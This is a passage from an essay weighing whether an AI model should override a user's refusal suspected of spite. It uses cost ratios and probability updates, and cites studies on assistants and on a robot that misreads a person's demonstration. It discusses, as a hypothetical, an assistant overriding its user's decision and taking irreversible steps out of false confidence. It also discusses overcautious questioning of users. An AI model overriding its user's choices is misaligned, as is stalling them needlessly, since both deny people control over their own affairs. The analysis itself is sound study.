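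One fact that would help to settle the matter is how often people regret their refusals. Let q be the share they regret, let a be the harm from overriding a refusal the user stands by, and let b be the harm from carrying out one they regret. Always overriding costs (1 − q) × a on average, and always complying costs q × b. Overriding is better only if

b / a > (1 − q) / q

If people regret one refusal in ten, overriding every refusal does less harm than carrying them all out only if carrying out a regretted refusal is more than nine times as harmful as overriding a sincere one. That is very unlikely when $2 is at stake, but easier to imagine for a letter that would end the partner's career.

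Responders accept more low offers when they have to wait, so q is above zero, but those experiments used short waits and small sums. A better study would ask people a week and a year later whether they still endorsed a refusal that had made them give up something substantial. If nearly all did, the case against overriding would be much stronger. Evidence that assistants make angry users more likely to carry out threats would strengthen the case for overriding, and so would evidence that spite is common. Kerschbamer's test classed only a minority of people as spiteful, but that would still be a large number of users.

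It also matters who would bear the loss. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to decide about their own lives, which covers the user's share of the account but not the partner's career. An assistant can therefore avoid both overriding the refusal and amplifying the revenge. The two fears conflict mainly when one act would cause both people a loss, as when the user's refusal would also bankrupt the partner.

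### Why false confidence is worse than doubt

Suppose a user refused out of fairness. One assistant gives fairness a probability of 25%. Another is almost sure the motive was spite and gives fairness 1%. The user then makes a series of remarks, each three times as likely to come from a fair-minded person as from anyone else. The first assistant reaches 50% after one remark. The second is still at 45% after four and passes 50% only with the fifth. An assistant that started at 0% would stay there no matter how many remarks the user made.

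The confident assistant is also likely to hear fewer such remarks. With the costs assumed for the settlement case, an assistant that is more than 93% sure of a motive has no reason to ask about it. It is also more willing to take steps the user can't reverse. False confidence therefore makes any of the five errors last longer and do more damage.

This is a mathematical argument, and it assumes that an uncertain system acts on its uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues simulated a case where uncertainty was not enough to prevent a bad result. A person showed a robot a route across lava to a goal, because it hadn't occurred to them that a route could end anywhere else. The robot assumed they had considered stopping short of the goal and rejected it. It ended up less certain about the person's wishes than if it had known which options they had considered, and it still performed worse by their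 standards. It had no way to ask, and acted on the average of its guesses.

Doubt also has drawbacks. Askell and colleagues warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. A user whose assistant questions every refusal may stop using it, or miss a deadline while it asks. When an offer is worth only $2, guessing wrong may well do less harm than asking.
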